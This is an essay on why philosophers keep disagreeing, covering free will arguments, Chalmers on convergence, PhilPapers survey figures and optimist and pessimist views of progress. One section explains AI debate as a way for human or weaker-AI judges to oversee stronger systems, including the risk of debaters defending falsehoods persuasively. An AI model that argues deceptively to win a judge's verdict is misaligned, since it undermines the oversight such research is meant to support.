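# Persistent Disagreement in Philosophy and the Limits of Argument

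## What it means for philosophers to disagree, converge and make progress

Free will is the capacity of persons to control their own actions, and philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about whether anyone has it. Most of the argument today concerns determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will*, Allison decides to walk her dog. If determinism is true, the state of the universe a hundred million years ago, together with the laws of nature, already guaranteed that she would. Philosophers disagree about whether her decision could still be free.

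Compatibilists think Allison could decide freely even if determinism is true. They think freedom depends on how a decision is made, for instance on whether it comes from her own desires and whether she would have decided differently given a good reason to stay in. This is a claim about what is possible, so a compatibilist may still doubt that people are in fact free. Libertarians (unrelated to the political movement) think that determinism would rule out freedom, that determinism is false, and that people do sometimes act freely. A third group denies that we have free will. Some of them think determinism is true and rules out freedom. Others think chance would not make us free, because if it is a matter of luck which reasons occur to Allison, she does not control that either.

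These positions are old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002), the Stoic Chrysippus held that causes outside and inside us determine everything we do, and that an action is still "up to us" when it comes about through our own choice. Alexander of Aphrodisias attacked the Stoics, arguing that a person who acts freely could have done otherwise with her character and circumstances exactly as they were. Many scholars regard him as the first clear libertarian. All three answers still have defenders. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 59% of the philosophers who answered in 2020 favored compatibilism, 19% libertarianism and 11% no free will.

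### What a philosophical argument is

An argument consists of starting statements, called premises, and an inference from them to a conclusion. It is valid if the premises could not all be true while the conclusion was false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example of a valid but unsound argument: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time machine, so all toasters are time machines. Anyone can check that this is valid without knowing anything about toasters, because validity depends only on the form of the sentences. Logic alone does not usually settle whether the premises are true.

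The Origination Argument, which incompatibilists (those who think determinism excludes freedom) use against compatibilism, shows what this means in a live dispute. In slightly shortened form it runs:

1. A person acts freely only if she is the ultimate source of her action.
2. If determinism is true, everything she does has its ultimate causes in events outside her control.
3. If everything she does has its ultimate causes outside her control, she is not its ultimate source.
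4. So if determinism is true, nobody acts freely.

The argument is valid. Premise 2 follows from what determinism means, and premise 3 from what "ultimate source" means, so compatibilists have to reject premise 1. Harry Frankfurt, for example, does so by proposing that a person's will is free when the desire that moves her to act is one she wants to be moved by. His account doesn't require her to have originated that desire. Opponents reply that somebody could brainwash Allison into wanting to go jogging and into approving of that want, and Frankfurt's account would then count her as free. Other compatibilists answer that free decisions must also respond to reasons. Unlike an ordinary Allison, a brainwashed Allison would set out with the dog even after seeing a blizzard on the news. The two sides agree on the logic but still disagree about what freedom requires, more or less as they did at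 the start.

Sometimes philosophers dispute the inference itself. The Consequence Argument, which Carl Ginet and Peter van Inwagen championed, starts from the premises that nobody has a choice about the distant past or about the laws of nature. If determinism is true, the past and the laws together entail everything anyone will ever do, so nobody has a choice about that either. This conclusion depends on a rule known as Beta. If N*p* means "*p* is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about it", Beta allows the step from N*p* and N(if *p*, then *q*) to N*q*. The rule looks safe when applied to simple examples. If nobody had a choice about a meteor striking the earth, and nobody had a choice about the fact that such a strike would wipe out thousands of species, then nobody had a choice about the extinctions.

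Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a problem with Beta in 1996. Combined with the rule that nobody has a choice about logical truths, Beta allows the step from N*p* and N*q* to N(*p* and *q*). But suppose Allison leaves a fair coin in her pocket. She has no choice about its not landing heads, because she cannot make a fair coin land heads, and the same is true of tails. Yet she does have a choice about its landing neither way, since she could have tossed it. Beta is therefore invalid as it stands. This does not show that compatibilism is true, because a flawed argument against it may still have a true conclusion.

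### Big questions, convergence and progress

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, David Chalmers (2014) lists big questions of philosophy, including whether we have free will and questions about the relation of mind and body, our knowledge of the external world, the basic principles of morality and the existence of a god. He suggests defining any field's big questions at a given time as the ones its members would count as big at that time.

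Collective convergence is a rise over time in the share of a field that gives the same answer to a question. If 40% of philosophers had accepted some answer in 1900 and 70% accepted it in 2000, the field would have converged on it to that extent. Chalmers stipulates that the questions must be those that were big at the start of the period. Disagreement helps keep a question on the list of big ones, so a field that had settled all its big questions of 1900 would still look divided to someone who asked only about its big questions today.

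The share of philosophers who give the most popular answer is a crude measure of agreement, and Chalmers mentions a finer one, Krippendorff's alpha. It equals 1 − (D<sub>o</sub>/D<sub>e</sub>), where D<sub>o</sub> is the disagreement observed between pairs of respondents and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is at chance level. If pairs of philosophers disagreed 30% of the time on a question where chance would produce 60%, alpha would be 0.5. The measure can also treat some answers as closer together than others, which helps when one question has two possible answers and another has five. Chalmers wants a variant that tracks agreement on one particular answer.

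A field converges to the truth when its members collectively converge on the correct answer. The definition requires correctness because a whole field can come to agree on a mistake. Convergence to the truth is therefore much harder to measure than agreement, since anyone who says whether it has happened has to take a side. Chalmers thinks philosophers have moved toward atheism and, to a lesser degree, toward physicalism, the view that the mind is physical. A theist who accepted his history would call the move toward atheism a step backward. Convergence to the truth is also possible only on questions that have correct answers, and some philosophers deny that ethical questions do. One philosopher or school may have found the truth about free will long ago, but that is not collective convergence if the rest of the field did not follow.

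Chalmers separates three questions that people tend to confuse: whether there is any progress in philosophy (the Existence Question), whether there is as much as in science (the Comparison Question), and, if there is less, why (the Explanation Question). He thinks the answer to the first is obviously yes. He answers no to the second because he thinks philosophers have not converged to the truth on their big questions as much as mathematicians and natural scientists have on theirs. These two answers are consistent, but people often talk past each other about progress because the pessimist is answering the Comparison Question while the optimist is answering the Existence Question.

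In *Disagreement, Progress, and the Goal of Philosophy*, Arnon Keren points out that progress is always relative to a goal. Nobody thinks philosophers aim at agreement for its own sake, so inferring from their disagreement that they have made little progress requires a premise about what they do aim at, such as true answers or shared knowledge of them. Keren also separates extreme pessimists, who think philosophy never progresses, from modest pessimists, who think it has progressed very little. In a survey he cites, 46.6% of philosophers endorsed the modest view and 41.7% thought there had been a lot of progress.

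### An old complaint

Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), called metaphysics the "battle-field of these endless controversies". He blamed principles that reach beyond all possible experience, where no observation can test them. In the preface to the second edition (1787), he argued that a subject has not yet become a science if its practitioners keep having to start again or cannot agree on how to proceed. He thought logic, mathematics and physics passed this test and metaphysics did not. He expected to change that, and in the first preface he claimed to have solved every metaphysical problem or at least supplied the key to it.

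Eighty years later, John Stuart Mill made the same complaint about ethics in *Utilitarianism* (1863). After more than two thousand years, he wrote, philosophers were still divided into the same camps and no nearer to agreeing on what makes an action right. Mill saw that mathematicians also disagree about their first principles, but that this does their results no harm, because nobody's confidence in algebra rests on a theory of what numbers are. He thought such disagreement did more damage in ethics, because rules of action take their point from the end they serve, so a dispute about the end is also a dispute about the rules. He held that "questions of ultimate ends are not amenable to direct proof", but believed that a person could still offer considerations strong enough to win rational assent.

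In the preface to *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore blamed philosophical disagreement on attempts to answer questions before finding out which question is being asked. Philosophers argue for "yes" or "no" when they have run together several questions, some of which deserve one answer and some the other. He thought many of the most glaring disagreements would disappear if philosophers made a resolute effort to separate these questions. But he also held that once we see exactly what it means to ask which things are good in themselves, we see that no evidence can bear on the answer. As Keren observes, hope like Moore's is now rare, and few philosophers expect much convergence on the big questions.

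### AI debate

People train AI systems partly by judging their answers, but some answers are too hard for a person to judge unaided. To address this, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Each system answers the same question, and the two then take turns making short statements. The judge, a person in the original proposal and sometimes a weaker AI model in later work, decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum and only winning is rewarded, so over many rounds of training the systems should learn whatever style of argument wins.

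The proposal depends on honest argument winning. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A debater who defends a falsehood has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to expose only one weak point. In their example, two systems debate where to go on vacation. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have listed every consideration for and against each place, but can follow this one dispute to a point that is easy to settle. Irving and colleagues say that experiments are needed to find out whether their central claim holds in a given setting.

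There is some evidence that debate improves people's judgment on factual matters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, before and after reading a debate between two copies of an AI model. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to a modest 57.6%, where guessing would score 50%. It did not rise when a single AI system argued for one answer. When weaker AI models were the judges, debate improved accuracy in some settings and lowered it in others.

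Carro and colleagues could measure accuracy because they had written down the right answers in advance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise reports tests only in verifiable domains. Many of the questions that people would like to put to a very capable AI system, such as what we owe to future generations or whether a machine is conscious, are unverifiable, meaning that no accepted test, proof or observation can confirm an answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), which used subjective questions, argues that such cases also matter for AI safety. Irving and colleagues conceded that one could easily believe in debate for telling cats from dogs in pictures but doubt it for complex moral questions.

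This is why the philosophical record bears on AI debate. The vacation dispute comes down to a fact about passports that the judge can check, while the dispute over the Origination Argument comes down to premise 1, which the judge has no way to look up. Philosophers have spent centuries answering such questions, attacking the weakest points in one another's answers and revising their own in reply, for readers able to follow the arguments. The comparison is imperfect, since philosophers are not trained to win a judge's verdict and future AI systems may argue far better than any of them. But no other evidence about how sustained argument affects opinion on unverifiable questions covers nearly as long a period.

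## The case that argument has not produced agreement on the big questions

Kant complained that metaphysicians keep having to start again. Chalmers defends a milder claim in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*. He accepts that philosophers have learned a great deal since Plato, but argues that there has been no large collective convergence to the truth on philosophy's big questions.

Chalmers calls convergence in philosophy "large" if it matches convergence over the same period in the hard sciences, by which he means mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. He leaves psychology and the social sciences out of the benchmark because researchers there have arguably converged less.

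His argument has two premises:

1. There has been no large collective convergence on philosophy's big questions.
2. If there has been no large collective convergence on these questions, there has been no large collective convergence to the truth on them.
3. So there has been no large collective convergence to the truth on philosophy's big questions.

Chalmers calls premise 1 the empirical premise and premise 2 the bridging premise. The bridging premise could be false, even though philosophers can hardly converge on true answers without converging. This is because "large" means "as much as in the hard sciences". Suppose that over a century agreement on the leading answers rose by 50 points in the sciences and by 20 in philosophy. Suppose also that scientists had mostly converged on mistakes, so that agreement on correct answers rose by only 10 points among them, while everything philosophers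 converged on was true. Philosophers would then have converged less than scientists overall, but more to the truth.

To rule this out, Chalmers only needs to assume that scientists, when they converge, are at least as likely as philosophers to converge on the truth. Someone might object that most scientific theories turn out to be false, so scientists mostly converge on falsehoods. Chalmers answers that the problem shrinks if we ask coarser questions, with a few options that cover every possibility. Chemists in 1910 had a mistaken picture of the atom, but they were right that matter consists of atoms. This seems a good enough defense of the bridging premise, and most of the dispute is about premise 1.

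### What philosophers believe now

The best evidence comes from two surveys that David Bourget and Chalmers ran through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2013) describes the first. In late 2009 they invited all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading departments to answer 30 questions, and 931 (47%) did. Respondents could accept an answer, lean toward it, or choose something else, such as "agnostic" or "the question is too unclear to answer". *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, also by Bourget and Chalmers, summarizes the second. They invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23%) answered between 50 and 100 questions each. PhilPapers' *2009 and 2020 articles* page lists no later survey, so the most recent figures are six years old.

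The table shows the percentages who accepted or leaned toward each answer on six of the questions. Idealists think the external world is in some way mental, skeptics think we cannot know about it, and non-skeptical realists think it exists outside our minds and that we know about it. Moral realists think there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion. In normative ethics, consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes, deontologists think some duties hold even when breaking them would have a better outcome, and virtue ethicists start from what makes a good character.

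| Question | Answer | 2009 | 2020, comparable departments | 2020, all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free will | Compatibilism | 59.1 | 62.8 | 59.2 |
| | Libertarianism | 13.7 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| | No free will | 12.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| Mind | Physicalism | 56.5 | 57.4 | 51.9 |
| | Non-physicalism | 27.1 | 25.8 | 32.1 |
| God | Atheism | 72.8 | 74.2 | 66.9 |
| | Theism | 14.6 | 12.5 | 18.9 |
| External world | Non-skeptical realism | 81.6 | 83.2 | 79.5 |
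| | Skepticism | 4.8 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| | Idealism | 4.3 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Meta-ethics | Moral realism | 56.4 | 59.9 | 62.1 |
| | Moral anti-realism | 27.7 | 25.8 | 26.1 |
| Normative ethics | Deontology | 25.9 | 22.5 | 32.1 |
| | Consequentialism | 23.6 | 21.3 | 30.6 |
| | Virtue ethics | 18.2 | 18.2 | 37.0 |

The last column is not comparable with the first. It covers a much wider range of departments, leaves out people who skipped the question or did not know the issue, and counts people who endorsed several answers once for each answer. This is why the ethical theories in that column add up to almost 100% even without the 18% who gave some other answer. The middle column covers only departments like those surveyed in 2009 and counts answers the way the 2009 survey did.

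We can measure disagreement by using these percentages to calculate the chance that two random respondents gave different answers. On free will in 2020, the chance that both were compatibilists is 0.592 × 0.592, or about 0.350. The chance that both were libertarians is 0.035, that both denied free will 0.013, and that both gave some other answer 0.013. These add up to about 0.41, so the chance that they differed is about 59%. The same calculation gives 35% for the external world and 74% for normative ethics in 2009. Four equally popular answers would give 75%. These numbers slightly understate the disagreement because they treat all "other" answers as the same.

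In 2009, only non-skeptical realism had the support of more than 80% of respondents. On 23 of the 30 questions, the leading answer had less than 60% support.

Even where a large majority of philosophers agree, they often disagree about closely related questions. Chalmers says the figure for the external world is somewhat misleading, since the biggest question there is arguably *how* we know about it. When he and Bourget asked in 2020 which reply to the skeptic is strongest, no reply got more than 23%. Similarly, 52% favored physicalism about the mind, but when asked specifically about consciousness, 33% chose functionalism (mental states are whatever plays a certain role in producing behavior and other mental states), 22% dualism, and 13% the theory that mental states are brain states. Moral realists disagree about whether moral facts are part of the natural world.

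This means that a figure like 80% overstates how much of a topic philosophers have settled. It doesn't by itself count against philosophy, since offering more answers would reduce agreement in any field. A fair comparison with science has to use questions that are about equally fine-grained.

### What philosophers think their colleagues believe

Philosophers are poor judges of how much they disagree. In 2009 Bourget and Chalmers also asked people to guess the results, and the 216 philosophers from the 99 departments who did so were off by about 15 percentage points on average. If we leave out the "other" answers, they expected 57% of their colleagues to be compatibilists when 69% were, and 53% to be moral realists when 67% were. On 19 of the 30 questions they picked the right majority view but thought it less popular than it was. So the common impression that philosophers agree on nothing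 is exaggerated, and a pessimist should rely on the survey figures instead.

Specialists' opinions do little to settle whether God exists. In 2020, 78% of the specialists in the philosophy of religion who took a side were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. This is weak evidence about the arguments for theism, because religious people may be more likely to take up the subject. But atheist philosophers plainly do not defer to philosophers of religion about God, whereas a chemist will usually take cosmologists' word for the age of the universe. Lewis Ross of the London School of Economics calls philosophers notoriously skeptical about deferring to one another, in an abstract reprinted in LSE's *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026).

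Some of the agreement among scientists comes from people accepting results they have never examined, so science may show more agreement than philosophy partly because of deference rather than stronger arguments. I doubt deference explains much of the difference, though, since scientists can defer to specialists mainly because the specialists agree among themselves.

### Change between 2009 and 2020

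Philosophers could disagree widely today and still be converging, if they disagreed even more in the past. To look for change, Bourget and Chalmers compared the 2009 results with the 2020 answers of 648 philosophers at 100 similar departments (27% of those invited there).

They measured change by what they call swing, which is an answer's relative strength in 2020 minus its relative strength in 2009. Relative strength is the percentage of respondents who chose that answer alone, minus the average of that percentage across all the answers on offer. In 2009, 59.1% chose compatibilism about free will, and the other two answers had 13.7% and 12.2%. The average was 28.3%, so compatibilism's relative strength was 30.8. In 2020 the figures were 62.8%, 12.8% and 10.0%, which average 28.5%, so its relative strength was 34.3. The swing toward compatibilism was therefore 3.5 points. This measure has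 the advantage of staying at zero if every answer gains or loses equally, for instance because fewer people chose "other".

The largest swing on any of the 30 questions was 7.5 points, away from invariantism, the view that the standard for knowledge is the same in every conversation. The swings on the big questions were smaller. Opinion moved 3.5 points toward compatibilism, 2.7 toward moral realism, 1.8 toward atheism, 1.3 toward non-skeptical realism and 1.1 toward physicalism. All five swings were toward the answer that was already ahead, as one would expect if philosophers were slowly converging. But in normative ethics, support for the three theories became slightly more even.

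Chance alone could produce shifts of three or four points in samples of a few hundred people, so the swings may not reflect any real change. If they are real, they could matter over a longer period. The share of compatibilists at comparable departments rose by 3.7 points in eleven years, and at that pace it would pass 90% in about eighty more years. Nobody has given a reason to expect the pace to continue, but eleven years is too short to rule out slow convergence, and plenty of big scientific questions have stayed open for longer.

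Bourget and Chalmers also compared the answers that the same people gave in both years. Most of the net changes were under 2 points, which they took to support the common impression that philosophers seldom change their views. This is probably right, but many people could change their views without producing a large net change. If thirty compatibilists became libertarians while thirty libertarians became compatibilists, the net change would be zero even though sixty people had changed their minds. This makes no difference to the question of convergence, because arguments that move as many people one way as the other do not produce agreement.

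The biggest swing among the same people was 5.9 points toward leaving a runaway trolley to kill five people rather than diverting it onto a track where it will kill one. This may not reflect any change of mind. In 2020 the survey added a case in which someone can save the five only by pushing a man off a footbridge. Among respondents who refused to push the man, 33% of those who saw the footbridge case first also refused to divert the trolley, compared with 16% of those who saw it second, so the added case could explain much of the swing. Bourget and Chalmers tested nine other pairs of related questions and found no significant effect of order, so this problem probably does not affect most of the results.

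The 2009 data offer little support for the idea that younger philosophers are coming to agree while older ones never change their minds. The strongest correlation that Bourget and Chalmers found between year of birth and any philosophical view was 0.146, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It concerned the laws of nature, and none of the other relatively strong correlations concerned free will, physicalism, God or ethics.

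### Who answered

More than three quarters of the philosophers invited in 2020 did not complete the survey, and those who did may differ from those who didn't. Bourget and Chalmers knew roughly the gender and specialization of everyone they had invited, so they could give more weight to respondents from groups that responded less often. Across the six questions in the table, only the figure for non-skeptical realism changed by more than 3 points, falling from 78.6% to 75.2% (counting people who skipped the question). They could not correct for traits they had no data on. If people with firm opinions are more likely to fill in surveys, for example, the true share of undecided philosophers is higher than the reported one.

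A more serious limit is that both surveys mostly cover analytic philosophy, the tradition dominant in English-speaking universities, which emphasizes explicit argument. About 80% of respondents in 2020 identified with it and 6% with the continental tradition, which descends from philosophers such as Hegel and Heidegger. Invitations outside the main English-speaking countries went only to philosophers who publish in English, and there were no questions from non-Western traditions. The figures are therefore poor evidence of what philosophers in China or India think. But the narrow sample is in some ways a strength for judging what argument can achieve, because the respondents have similar training, read many of the same papers and care a great deal about argument, and they still disagree. A wider sample would probably show more disagreement, though nobody has surveyed one.

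A critic in The Point objected that the survey asks philosophers to choose among two or three set answers, while much of the philosophy he values challenges the question. Wittgenstein, for example, argued that disputes between philosophical "isms" do not hold up when examined closely. If the critic is right, a survey could record a stalemate on a question that some philosophers have shown to be confused. Respondents could call a question too unclear to answer, but in 2009 only 2.8% did so for free will and 6.3% for the mind. Some people who thought the survey misguided may have ignored the invitation. But if Wittgenstein's arguments had convinced most analytic philosophers that these questions are confused, more of them would presumably have said so.

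### Hilbert's problems and Russell's

A proper test of Chalmers's thesis would need surveys from 1809 and 1909 in which philosophers listed and answered their big questions, and matching surveys of mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. No such surveys exist, so Chalmers compares two lists from the start of the twentieth century as a partial substitute.

In 1900 David Hilbert posed 23 problems for mathematicians. By Chalmers's count in 2014, they had clearly solved around ten and partly solved another seven. In 1912 Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy*, on questions such as whether material objects exist and whether we can justify expecting the future to resemble the past. Chalmers thinks that none of Russell's problems has led to universal agreement, and almost none to anything close. His count is now out of date for mathematics, where AI systems have recently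 proved results that had been open for decades, which widens the gap between the two fields.

The two lists are not perfectly matched. Hilbert was setting tasks for researchers, while Russell was introducing general readers to philosophy, so Hilbert had more reason to choose problems that somebody might solve. Most of Hilbert's problems are also much narrower than "does matter exist?". Philosophers may have settled more of the narrow questions they were working on in 1912. But Chalmers's thesis concerns the big questions, and it is hard to think of any list of big questions from around 1900 on which philosophers have settled ten out of 23.

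### Questions that left philosophy

The most popular reply among philosophers is that the comparison is unfair. Physics, psychology, economics and linguistics were all once part of philosophy. When people find a reliable way to answer some group of philosophical questions, they set up a new discipline and stop calling the questions philosophical. Critics are therefore judging philosophers only on the questions that nobody knows how to answer.

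Chalmers partly accepts this objection but has several replies. One is that physics was largely separate from philosophy by 1809, so philosophers cannot take credit for convergence among physicists since then. Psychology, logic, linguistics and economics separated later, but he thinks the questions they resolved were only a small fraction of philosophy's big questions in 1809 or 1909. Even if philosophers got full credit for resolving them, philosophy would still show much less convergence than the hard sciences.

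He also points out that the new disciplines often left the original big questions behind. Psychologists have learned a lot about memory and perception, but they have not settled how the mind relates to the body, nor have linguists settled the deepest questions about meaning. Logicians and physicists have come closer, though arguably they too left some of the biggest questions open.

Someone who says that philosophers disagree because the solved questions have left the field accepts Chalmers's thesis and offers an incomplete explanation of it. A hospital ward may contain only ill people because the staff send the healthy ones home, but this does not explain why a particular patient is ill. Similarly, the departure of solved questions explains why the remaining ones are all unsolved, but not why free will is still unsolved when the motion of the planets is not. Unless this is luck, something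 about free will, or about us, must make the question hard to settle.

I think these replies succeed, and the objection is even less help to someone defending the power of argument. Galileo's successors settled how bodies fall with experiments and mathematics that Aristotle's followers could check, not by arguing better. If the questions that left philosophy are mostly ones for which people found an accepted test or proof, then their departure is evidence for the power of tests and proofs. It gives us little reason to expect that further argument would settle questions that still have no such method.

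### Settled questions in philosophy, open questions in science

Some big questions may have been settled without giving rise to a new discipline, and philosophers may have stopped listing them. Chalmers's examples are the question of whether all people are equal and perhaps questions about certain versions of idealism. He grants that such cases count against the claim that philosophy has made no progress. But he thinks settled questions make up a smaller share of the big questions in philosophy than in the hard sciences, and that agreement about equality partly reflects a change in society.

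This is the reply I find least secure, because nobody has counted how many questions philosophers have settled. We probably underestimate the number, because we notice the old questions that people still argue about and tend to forget the rest. The same bias affects our view of science, but settled results there are harder to overlook because scientists teach them in textbooks. A historian could improve on Chalmers's guess by listing the main questions of philosophers in 1809 and checking what became of each.

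Scientists also disagree about some big questions, including how life began, how to interpret quantum mechanics, and whether natural selection acts on genes, organisms or groups. Chalmers replies that the last two are largely philosophical questions, so disagreement about them fits his contrast between science and philosophy. This reply risks circularity if "philosophical" comes to mean "not settled". But he does not need it, since he accepts that the origin of life is an ordinary scientific question that is still open, and his thesis requires only that scientists have settled a much larger share of their big questions than philosophers have. Hilbert's list makes that plausible, at least for mathematics.

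A last possibility is that scientists agreed more than philosophers to begin with. If agreement had gone from 80% to 95% among scientists and from 30% to 50% among philosophers, philosophers would have converged more but would still disagree more. Chalmers accepts that this is mathematically possible but finds it implausible. Scientists in any period usually disagree about the questions they then consider big, and later come close to unanimity on many of them.

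### Two more pessimistic views

Peter van Inwagen, whom Chalmers takes as his starting point, goes further than Chalmers. In a 2004 paper he called disagreement in philosophy "pervasive and irresoluble". He wrote that if most philosophers accept any thesis at all, it is a negative one, for example that knowledge is not simply justified true belief. He conceded that particle physicists also disagree at the frontier of their subject, but they have a large body of settled theory behind it, whereas the cutting edge of philosophy "is pretty much the whole of it".

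Van Inwagen calls the disagreement irresoluble, which is a claim about the future that Chalmers does not make. Van Inwagen also extends the claim from the big questions to nearly all philosophical questions. The surveys are evidence against this broader claim, because most philosophers accept some positive theses. In 2020, 73% of respondents thought that we can know some things independently of experience, and 72% were realists about science.

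On the other hand, his example of a settled negative thesis is less settled than he supposed. Someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock has a true belief and a good reason for it, but does not seem to *know* the time. Philosophers usually think cases like this refuted the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Yet when Bourget and Chalmers asked about the analysis of knowledge in 2020, 24% of the roughly one thousand people who answered chose justified true belief. Some of them may have taken the label loosely, but that is still a surprisingly high figure for one of the standard examples of agreement in philosophy.

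Dietrich (2011) takes the most extreme view in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*. He thinks that apart from modern language and logic, philosophy is the same today as it was three thousand years ago. He imagines Aristotle visiting a modern university. Aristotle is shocked to learn in a physics lecture that a feather and an iron ball fall at the same rate in a vacuum, and in a biology lecture that all life on Earth is related. But in a metaphysics class on essences and an ethics class on virtue, he understands the discussion and raises his hand to point out some errors.

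Dietrich finds the same contrast in what people read. Physicists regard Einstein's theory of relativity as true, so they learn it from modern textbooks and rarely open his papers. Philosophers still study the original works of Frege and Wittgenstein, who wrote at about the same time as Einstein, because they regard their theories as interesting rather than true. Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey offers some support for this, since more respondents identified with Aristotle than with any other dead philosopher.

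Dietrich thinks that neither philosophers nor scientists can usually convince their opponents. Einstein never accepted quantum mechanics. The biologist David Sloan Wilson has argued for decades that natural selection can act on groups, but he has not persuaded Richard Dawkins. In science, however, the better theory wins over the next generation, and Dietrich says this never happens in philosophy. Philosophers' ages were weakly linked to their views in 2009, which is consistent with his claim.

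Dietrich considers the objection that philosophers now know slavery is wrong. He answers that activists and politicians brought about that change and philosophers had to catch up. Philosophers also still can't agree on why slavery is wrong, which he thinks was their job to explain. Others point to new ideas, such as the logic of possibility and necessity. Dietrich replies that if these were advances, they should have led to theories that philosophers widely accept as true.

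Dietrich's own explanation generalizes an idea of Thomas Nagel's. We seem free when we look at our choices from the inside, but not when we look at ourselves from the outside, as physical objects. Nagel thinks we can't give up either point of view. Dietrich thinks every philosophical problem involves a similar clash between points of view, though not always between the inside and the outside view. He admits that this explanation is itself philosophy, so by his own account it will not convince other philosophers.

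Dietrich's evidence supports Chalmers's thesis better than it supports his own. The Aristotle story shows that philosophers still discuss Aristotle's topics and find his answers worth defending, but not that they have learned nothing about those topics since. Dietrich himself says that Aristotle could not have imagined some of the logic that metaphysicians now use. Slezak (2018) avoids this difficulty in *Is There Progress in Philosophy?* by arguing only that certain persistent controversies about the mind are essentially unchanged since the seventeenth century.

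Dietrich's answer to the objection about new ideas also assumes that something counts as progress only if it leads to widely accepted theories, which his opponents deny. Even if we grant the assumption, "no progress" is a very strong claim, because a little convergence to the truth would refute it. Chalmers takes the big questions of 1809 and suggests that 10–20% more philosophers may have had true beliefs about them in 2009 than in 1809, on the optimistic assumption that philosophers have been moving in the right direction. That is a guess, but it is compatible with everything in the surveys, and it would be a modest gain for two centuries of argument.

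## The case that philosophy has solved many of its problems

In *Is there Progress in Philosophy? A brief case for optimism*, Daniel Stoljar defends what he calls reasonable optimism, the view that philosophers have solved reasonably many of their big problems in the past, so we should expect them to solve reasonably many, though not all, in the future. He thinks they have solved two of the most famous, Descartes's problem about mind and matter and Hume's about induction. He gives these examples in reply to Francis Crick, who helped to discover the structure of DNA and once said that as far as anyone can tell, no philosopher has ever solved a philosophical problem.

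Stoljar's case depends on separating a topic from the questions people ask about it. Historians have written about the fall of Rome for centuries, but their questions have changed somewhat, and nobody infers from the topic's age that they have learned nothing. The relation between mind and body is also a very old topic, but Descartes asked a particular question about it in 1641, with particular assumptions built in. Stoljar thinks we should judge progress by what happened to that question, rather than by whether people still write about minds and bodies.

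### Descartes on mind and matter

Descartes held that matter is nothing more than extension, meaning length, breadth and depth. We know from geometry what extension is, so he thought we have a clear idea of what a body is. He thought we also have a clear idea of thinking, and that this idea includes nothing about size or shape. He argued that if we understand both this well, we can see that a thinking thing is distinct from a body.

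Stoljar restates the problem as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Every truth is either about extension or settled by truths about extension.
2. Truths about thought, if there are any, are neither about extension nor settled by truths about extension.
3. There are truths about thought, for example that I am thinking now.

Claim 1 is materialism as Descartes understood it. He rejected it only because of minds. He still believed that every truth about *matter* is a truth about extension, which is why he could conclude that thought is not material. After his death, philosophers and scientists came to reject claim 1 for a different reason. They decided that matter fills space, so even some truths about a stone are not truths about extension.

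This removes Descartes's reason for dualism. Even if he is right that no arrangement of shapes and sizes adds up to a thought, some arrangement of matter might, because there is more to matter than shape and size. His argument also needs a clear understanding of matter, which nobody can claim while it is an open question what fills space. Stoljar claims only that Descartes's argument gives us no reason to reject materialism, not that materialism has been proved.

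Leibniz argued that if bodies were mere extension, they would not resist being moved, and Locke argued that a body must be solid as well as extended. But Newton's physics, which gave bodies mass and explained their motions by forces, probably did more than either of them to change people's minds. If so, people solved this problem partly by measurement, and the solution is weaker evidence for what argument can do alone.

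### Hume on induction

Induction is reasoning from what we have observed to what we have not, as when someone concludes that all emeralds are green because all the ones observed so far have been. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that such reasoning is never rational. On Stoljar's account this problem is also a conflict between three claims:

1. Every reasonable belief about a matter of fact either comes from perception or follows logically from beliefs that do.
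2. Reasonable beliefs about the future, if there are any, neither come from perception nor follow logically from beliefs that do.
3. There are reasonable beliefs about the future, for example that I will have dinner tonight.

Claim 2 is hard to dispute, because there is no contradiction in supposing that every observed emerald is green and the next one is blue. Claim 1 implies deductivism, the view that good reasons must logically guarantee their conclusions. If deductivism is true, induction is irrational. But hardly any philosophers now accept deductivism. Most think evidence can make a belief reasonable by making it probable enough, as dark clouds give us good reason to expect rain. Stoljar says that without deductivism, we no longer have Hume's reason for calling induction irrational.

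This is the weaker of his two examples, because Hume's argument may not need deductivism. Hume also considered defending induction on the grounds that it has worked so far and so will probably go on working. He objected that this defense is itself an induction, and so assumes what it is supposed to show. Philosophers still argue about how to answer him and about which inductions are good. In the 1950s Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone observes them before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald observed so far is grue as well as green, yet nobody concludes that emeralds dug up after that date will be blue. Philosophers now largely agree that evidence can support a conclusion without guaranteeing it, but many of them would say that Hume's problem was to explain why it does.

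### Boundary problems

Stoljar calls both of these boundary problems. Each combines the claims that there is a certain limit on what can be true, known or reasonably believed, that something would go beyond this limit if it existed, and that it does exist. He thinks philosophers solved both problems by rejecting the first claim.

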